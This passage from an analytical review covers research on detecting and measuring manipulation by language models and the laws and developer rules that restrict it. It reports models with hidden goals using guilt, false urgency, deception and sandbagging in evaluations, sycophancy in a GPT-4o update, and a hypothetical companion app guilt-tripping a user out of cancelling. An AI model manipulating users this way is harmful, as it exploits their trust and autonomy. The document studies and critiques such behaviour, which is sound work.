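Tone of voice might reveal manipulation that the words alone do not. In *Detecting Mental Manipulation in Speech via Synthetic Multi‑Speaker Dialogue*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) turned the film dialogues into speech, giving each speaker a consistent artificial voice and joining the lines of each dialogue into a single recording. They gave an audio model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, four labelled examples, then ran it five times on each new recording and took the majority answer.

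In Chen's dissertation, which includes this study, the model caught 87 of 250 manipulative recordings (35%) and wrongly flagged 16 of the 90 non-manipulative ones (18%). Its overall accuracy was 47%, while labeling every recording manipulative would have scored 74%. In early trials, two other audio models, SALMONN and Gemini-2.5-Pro, often mistook an agitated voice for a sign of manipulation. A chatbot with this fault might classify a user sobbing about her boss as manipulative.

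The voices were synthetic, and an actor might have delivered the lines very differently, so the study does not show that tone is useless. The labels are also uncertain. When people judged 100 of the dialogues again, they often disagreed with the original labels, which annotators had based on text alone. Chen takes this as evidence that the perception of manipulation depends partly on whether people read or hear a conversation. It could also mean that people disagree about manipulation in any medium.

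### Recognising a pattern over time

Some manipulation is visible only across many conversations. Kandala, Manchanda and colleagues (2026) point out that "I'm just worried about you" can be support or coercive control, depending on the relationship and what has happened before. Their system, *EchoGuard*, is meant to help people recognise manipulation by others.

After a troubling exchange, an EchoGuard user records what the other person said, her own feelings and what she thinks caused them. EchoGuard stores this in a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts about people, events, phrases and emotions. It searches the graph for six tactics, including guilt induction and gaslighting (making someone doubt her own memory or perception). It also looks for events that upset the user a great deal when she can't confidently say why.

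If EchoGuard finds a pattern, it asks the user a question, such as "What assumptions about obligation did that phrase rely on?" It does not say that somebody is manipulating the user, and its instructions forbid it to call anyone an abuser or tell the user to leave. Kandala and colleagues want users to reach their own conclusions, partly because people tend to resist being told what to think.

EchoGuard's memory is an advantage over judging single messages. One sad goodbye may be harmless, but a record of 40 in a month, each followed by another hour of conversation, would be hard to dismiss. However, the record contains only what the user chooses to enter, and people often feel upset without knowing why after an honest disagreement as well as after manipulation. EchoGuard also lowers its sensitivity when a user finds its questions unhelpful, which could make it least sensitive for someone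 whose partner has convinced her that nothing is wrong.

EchoGuard's own method comes close to manipulation. When it detects possible manipulation, it doesn't tell the user but asks questions that lead her to the same conclusion. If she comes to agree, this could well meet the conditions of belief change, intent and concealment. The best defence of the method is that the questions direct her to evidence she can judge for herself, but they would be less leading if she could also see what the system had concluded and the records behind it.

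Kandala and colleagues have proposed a randomised trial but report no results. The trial would sensibly include stories about people who are assertive but not manipulative, to measure false alarms.

### How often language models manipulate

Developers also need to know whether their own models manipulate people. The largest evaluation of this, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), studied Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. A third read one-sided information cards, and the others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of swaying them in one direction. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics and the other only to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone.

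A language model searched the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% from the version given only a hidden goal. So a hidden goal can be enough to produce some manipulative wording, even in a model told to be honest.

More cues did not reliably bring more influence. On policy, both versions changed people's beliefs more than the cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. On investments, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening beliefs that people already leaned towards, but not at reversing opposing ones. On health, the version with only a goal strengthened beliefs less than the cards did. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less belief change, and maligning others with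 more. The model may have turned to guilt when somebody was already resisting.

The outcome measures cannot distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion either, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call them measures of persuasive efficacy. A person who changed her mind because of a good argument counts the same as one who gave in to pressure.

The judge's accuracy depended heavily on how clear the cases were. On examples that experts had labelled as clearly containing a cue or not, it was right 94.8% of the time and caught 93.8% of the cues. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the examples without a cue. On a harder set of replies that an earlier judge had flagged, its accuracy against human labels was only 57.3%, and about 30% of its flags were wrong. The human labels were also unreliable. On a small sample, experts agreed with the judge only slightly more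 often than chance would predict, and with the non-experts slightly less often.

Even the good result could be inadequate in everyday use. Suppose one reply in 100 contains a cue. Out of 10,000 replies, the judge would catch about 94 of the 100 with cues and wrongly flag about 450 of the other 9,900, so roughly five out of six flags would be mistakes. This might be acceptable if people reviewed every flag, but not if the system blocked flagged replies automatically.

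### When a kind sentence counts against the model

Akbulut and colleagues did not test companionship or mental health, where empathic agents are most likely to be used. The benchmark *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is closer to these settings, because the user is looking for emotional support in 200 of its 1,000 scenarios. In every scenario, each of 13 models held a four-turn conversation with GPT-4o, which played the user. GPT-4o also scored the conversations from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies.

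Four models averaged more than 30 points out of 150: Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus. All four were among the five most capable models in a public ranking. The other, GPT-5.4, scored much lower, so a more capable model is not necessarily more manipulative.

These scores do not measure how models behave with ordinary users. The prompt gave each model a hidden objective and a description headed "User Vulnerabilities", with instructions to plan how to reach the objective and not to mention it. Two of the three most common strategies, tactical deception and strategic sandbagging, essentially consist of hiding one's aim, so models could earn points for them by following the prompt.

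The third was gaining trust through flattery or excessive empathy. It was especially common in the emotional support scenarios, as was encouraging the user to depend on the AI. But the judge's instructions made it hard for a comforting reply to score zero. Even "one extra empathetic sentence" could count as manipulation if the model had planned it, and the judge was told not to give zeros lightly. Any agent that works out what a user feels and then chooses kind words is planning its empathy. EmoLLM, for example, writes down a strategy before every considered reply, so a judge with these instructions might mark it down.

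Another experiment suggests that the judge does raise false alarms. Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to give complete, objective information, respect the user's autonomy and avoid emotional influence. Its scores for creating dependence and for emotional blackmail fell by 1.41 and 1.03 points, but its scores for tactical deception and strategic sandbagging rose. The benchmark defines sandbagging partly as posing as neutral, so a judge biased towards finding hidden aims may classify real neutrality as a pose. Yue and colleagues think the increases may reflect more cautious wording rather than harmful manipulation.

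Human annotators also scored 1,680 of the conversations, and their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.46. The two sets of scores therefore share only about a fifth of their variation, though Yue and colleagues call the correlation strong evidence that the judge is reliable. Before comparing the scores, the researchers put every scorer on a common scale because some people gave far higher scores than others. As a result, the comparison can't show whether the judge finds too much manipulation overall.

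The benchmark also doesn't establish which tactics work on people. Simulated users resisted less in conversations with higher manipulation scores (a correlation of −0.89). But the same judge scored both the manipulation and the resistance, and the researchers had told the simulated users to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the AI targeted a weakness.

To measure how often a detector mistakes comfort for manipulation, researchers would have to test it on comfort they know to be honest. They could mix replies from crisis-line volunteers with equally warm replies from a chatbot that has a hidden sales target, then ask the detector to separate them. If the chatbot had not yet mentioned what it was selling, the detector would probably do little better than chance, because the evidence would be in the chatbot's instructions and not in the conversation.

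## How laws and standards draw the line

A court can often order the operator to hand over the chatbot's instructions, which are not available to a detector that analyzes only the conversation. The court then looks for different things under different laws. Some laws require operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine or to help users in a crisis, while a few restrict emotional influence itself.

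### Technique, distortion and harm in the EU

The European Union's AI Act contains the most general ban on manipulation by AI. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, gives 2 February 2025 as the date from which the Act's prohibitions applied. Article 5(1)(a) bans the sale or use of an AI system if three conditions hold:

- Technique: the system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
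- Distorted behaviour: the aim or effect is to impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes one she would not otherwise have made.
- Significant harm: this causes serious harm to her or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "or effect" mean that an investigator does not have to prove that a chatbot company wanted to distort anyone's decisions. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the ban can also cover a system that picked up manipulative techniques in training, for example by learning to game human feedback. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained did something like this.

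The guidelines also allow persuasion that appeals to emotions as well as reason, as long as it is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to decide. The Act's preamble protects psychological treatment that meets legal and medical standards, and ordinary lawful advertising. An empathic agent may therefore comfort people and even argue with them.

Whether the ban applies depends largely on harm, as two of the Commission's examples show. A therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking is not banned, because the Commission does not consider any stress users feel while quitting to be significant harm. The Commission thinks a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people attached to it and encourages addiction-like use may lead to significant harm, including suicidal behaviour.

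The recruiter's chatbot could well fail the test. It hides its aim, the user resigns when she would otherwise have waited, and losing her income could harm her seriously. The operator who charges by the hour has a better chance of passing, since one late night is a small harm. But harm can build up, and months of such nights might be enough to fail.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first ban, it requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it does not require a particular technique. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes the two bans as complementary. They still leave a gap, because the list of vulnerabilities does not include loneliness or distress. Only the first ban could cover an operator who targets lonely people in general, unless their loneliness is connected with something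 on the list, such as old age.

The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out when they were still a draft, and courts may interpret the Act differently. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Reading emotions at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Outside these exceptions, the ban applies however the inferences are used, so an investigator has to show only what the system infers and where, not that it manipulated or harmed anyone.

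The ban makes sense where one side has power over the other. An employer who knows which staff are anxious can use the information in a pay negotiation, and employees can't easily refuse to be observed. But the ban also stops an AI tutor from detecting frustration in a pupil's face. The Commission interprets the medical exception narrowly, so a company cannot use it to justify general monitoring of stress.

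The Commission also limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice. If the user typed her account of the humiliation into her employer's chatbot, the chatbot could infer her anger from the text without breaking this rule, even though the text reveals more than her face would.

### Notices and crisis duties in California and New York

California's first law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), has been in force since January 2026. An operator must disclose that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. The operator must also have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take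 a break.

SB 243 does not ban emotional manipulation, although a legislative analysis, *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), describes the bill's purpose as addressing "emotional manipulation risks". A person who sues must show that a missing notice or safeguard injured them, and can then claim at least $1,000 per violation. A chatbot that discloses it is an AI and refers suicidal users to a helpline is still allowed to plead with other users to keep chatting.

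New York's first companion law is similar. It took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) requires a crisis protocol and a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. Operators must give the notice at the start of a conversation, though they need not do so more than once a day, and repeat it every three hours during long conversations. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

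The law defines a companion narrowly. The system must remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. An agent that remembered past conversations and discussed personal matters, but waited for users to bring up their feelings, might fall outside the law no matter how attached users became to it.

Notices also address only one kind of concealment, because they don't disclose how the operator earns money. The people who kept talking to Jessie out of politeness did so even though they already knew it was a chatbot.

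### Laws that restrict emotional influence

Both states have now passed stricter rules for children, but neither state's new rules apply yet. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's new law on 28 October. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 unsafe features that operators may not provide to minors. They include flattery, suggesting that the chatbot has human emotions, and any output framed as the chatbot's own "personal opinions or emotional appeals". Operators may offer these features to adults only after checking their age. The attorney general needs to show only that a chatbot had such a feature, not that anyone was harmed. Penalties can include up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

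These rules would stop a companion chatbot from telling a teenager that it will be sad if she leaves, but they would also stop a good deal of honest support. The chatbot may respond when she says she feels humiliated, but it may not ask unprompted questions about her emotions that go beyond a direct response. It also may not use what she told it about her health or personal life more than 12 hours earlier. If she hinted at self-harm last night, the text has no clear exception that would let the chatbot ask about it this evening. Telling her "I'm worried about you, so please tell your mother" might also count as a forbidden emotional appeal.

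California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September, is more selective. The full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent a chatbot from doing any of the following with a child, among other things:

- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently
- claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion
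- asking for purchases framed as necessary to maintain the relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- praising the child out of proportion to the context

Here the chatbot can still comfort a child, provided it does not encourage her to depend on it. Operators must disable long-term memory by default, but the definition of long-term memory exempts information needed for the child's safety. The default time limits are one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change them. Operators also need a risk assessment and, eventually, independent audits. Auditors may see internal documents, which at least gives someone outside the company a chance to examine how it built the chatbot.

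Most of these duties begin on 1 July 2027. The same act deletes SB 243's special protections for known minors and does not delay the deletion, so California's children may have fewer protections in the first half of 2027 than they do now.

China's rules apply to adults as well. Five government bodies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to sustain emotional interaction with the public, as translated in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* reports that providers may not use emotional manipulation to induce irrational decisions or infringe users' legitimate rights. Platforms must also detect emotional distress, intervene in crises and limit excessive use (Xinhua, 2026). China therefore requires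 some computational empathy, which New York's new law restricts for minors.

*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares China's draft with the first New York and California laws. Xin argues that American regulation leaves users to manage their own relationships with AI and intervenes mainly to prevent extremes such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and tries to build social values into the design. This contrast was fair when only the first state laws existed. The new state laws move American regulation closer to China's approach, but mainly for children.

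### Standards and developers' own rules

Engineers also have a voluntary standard, IEEE 7014-2024, published in June 2024. It covers systems that identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotions and cognitive states, which would include nearly every agent described so far, from the email assistant with five emotions to PAIR. The IEEE working group says the standard offers guidance to promote human flourishing and protect users from "bias, abuse or exploitation". In February, IEEE (2026) approved an extension, IEEE 7014.1, which covers general-purpose AI marketed as a companion, assistant or partner.

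A design team can use such a standard to decide which questions to ask before release. But companies are free to ignore it, and exploited users cannot sue under it. It would have more force if a regulator or a large customer required companies to follow it.

The companies that train the models publish rules too. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude must not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reasoning, and may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. These conditions on emotional appeals are close to Brinton's tests for a good emotional argument. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should treat that as a sign that something has gone wrong. Businesses that build products on Claude can change its style, but they may not use it to manipulate users against the users'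 own interests.

The constitution allows Claude to support someone who relies on it emotionally, while helping her find other sources of support. The reliance is acceptable, roughly, if she would approve of it on reflection. OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for model behaviour, has had a section on real-world ties since October 2025. Under that section, models should not encourage isolation or emotional reliance, and neither users nor businesses can switch it off.

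These rules make finer distinctions than most of the laws, but each developer writes its own rules and judges whether its model complies. OpenAI's rules already prohibited sycophancy when the GPT-4o update of April 2025 made ChatGPT more sycophantic. A companion app can also avoid both companies' rules by using an open model.

### A companion that pleads with a customer

Suppose a woman tries to cancel her subscription to a companion app. The companion writes, "Please don't. You're all I have, and I'll be so lonely without you." She feels guilty and pays for another month. The app has a working crisis protocol and has told her that it is an AI. The table shows how each law would probably apply if she lived in its jurisdiction.

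| Law | Status in December 2026 | If she is 30 | If she is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Allowed, unless significant harm is likely | Her age may count as a vulnerability, but harm is still required |
| California SB 243 | In force | Allowed | Allowed |
| New York's 2025 law | In force | Allowed | Allowed |
| New York's 2026 law | Begins 1 January 2027 | Allowed after an age check | Banned |
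| California SB 1119 | Main duties begin 1 July 2027 | Allowed if the operator has determined her age | Operator must take reasonable measures to prevent it |
| China's rules | In force | Probably banned | Probably banned |

In the EU, the first two conditions are fairly easy to meet, because the companion's claim to be lonely is almost certainly false and the woman would have cancelled without it. But one month's fee is hardly significant harm. The answer might change if the app kept an isolated woman paying for years while she fell into debt.

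SB 1119 fits the case best of the American laws because the companion presents a payment as necessary to keep the relationship going. The law may also protect adults, since an operator that does not determine users' ages must give everyone most of the children's protections.

Under China's rules, a regulator would have to decide whether a user was irrational to pay for another month. The draft had a provision that would be easier to apply. According to Zhitong Caijing's *Notice of the State Internet Information Office seeking public comments* (2025), providers of emotional support would have to offer a convenient exit, let users leave, and stop the service promptly when asked. An inspector could check compliance by pressing the exit button, without having to know what the user felt or what the company intended.

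Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules would both count against the plea, because it is an inaccurate appeal to emotion and encourages the woman to think that the companion depends on her. The app could still send a message saying that the company is sorry to lose her as a customer, with a clear button to finish cancelling.

### Enforcement so far

The best-known cases rely mainly on older, more general laws. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists Italy's €5 million fine against Replika under data protection law, settlements in five wrongful-death cases and a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. The Italian case was partly about age verification, and failures there are much easier to prove than manipulation.

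On 14 October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their claim that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping to plan violence. The states treat agreeableness as part of the harm, even though it is legal by itself. OpenAI replied that it has built strong protections for young users and continues to improve them. The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

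When a company fails, its user models may pass to a new owner. Character.AI's owner is bankrupt, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a filing by 40 attorneys general about any sale of the business. The company holds private conversations about users' mental health, relationships and emotional struggles. A buyer could reverse the company's voluntary restrictions on what minors can do. Even if a user had good reason to trust the companion she confided in, a new owner could use the records of those conversations to find her weaknesses.

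### Too high or too vague

One objection to the EU's threshold is that significant harm is hard to prove and comes too late. An investigator would have to show how the user would have fared without the chatbot, which Carroll and colleagues found difficult even in principle. The best reply is that the EU also has an older ban on unfair commercial practices alongside Article 5. That ban covers misleading and aggressive sales tactics that change a consumer's decision, without requiring significant harm, and seems better suited to the cancelled subscription. The AI Act's penalties are also severe enough to justify a high threshold.

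American laws focus on children and suicide. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that they should instead treat emotional dependence as a risk at every age. But adults have a stronger claim than children to choose a clingy companion, as in the lighthouse keeper role-play. A law could respect that choice and still ban companions from pleading when a user tries to cancel.

Vagueness is a problem for the broader rules. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told Levy that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) also criticise China's rules for imprecise concepts and for leaving the position of the regulated companies unclear. They propose combining general definitions with lists of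 examples, and considering users' mental state when deciding who is vulnerable.

The law firm Freshfields notes that the European Commission expects Article 5 to be applied case by case, which allows for context but makes it harder for a company to know in advance whether its design is legal. Regulators can reduce this uncertainty by issuing more detailed rules, as New York's attorney general has the power to do.

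More precise wording would also be easier to evade. If a law banned only pleas and guilt, an app could switch to "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", the kind of hint that kept people longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. That message contains no flattery or obvious emotional appeal. A general ban on manipulation might cover it, but only if a court agreed that arousing curiosity was manipulative. A duty to stop when the user asks to leave would cover such hints as well as pleas and guilt.
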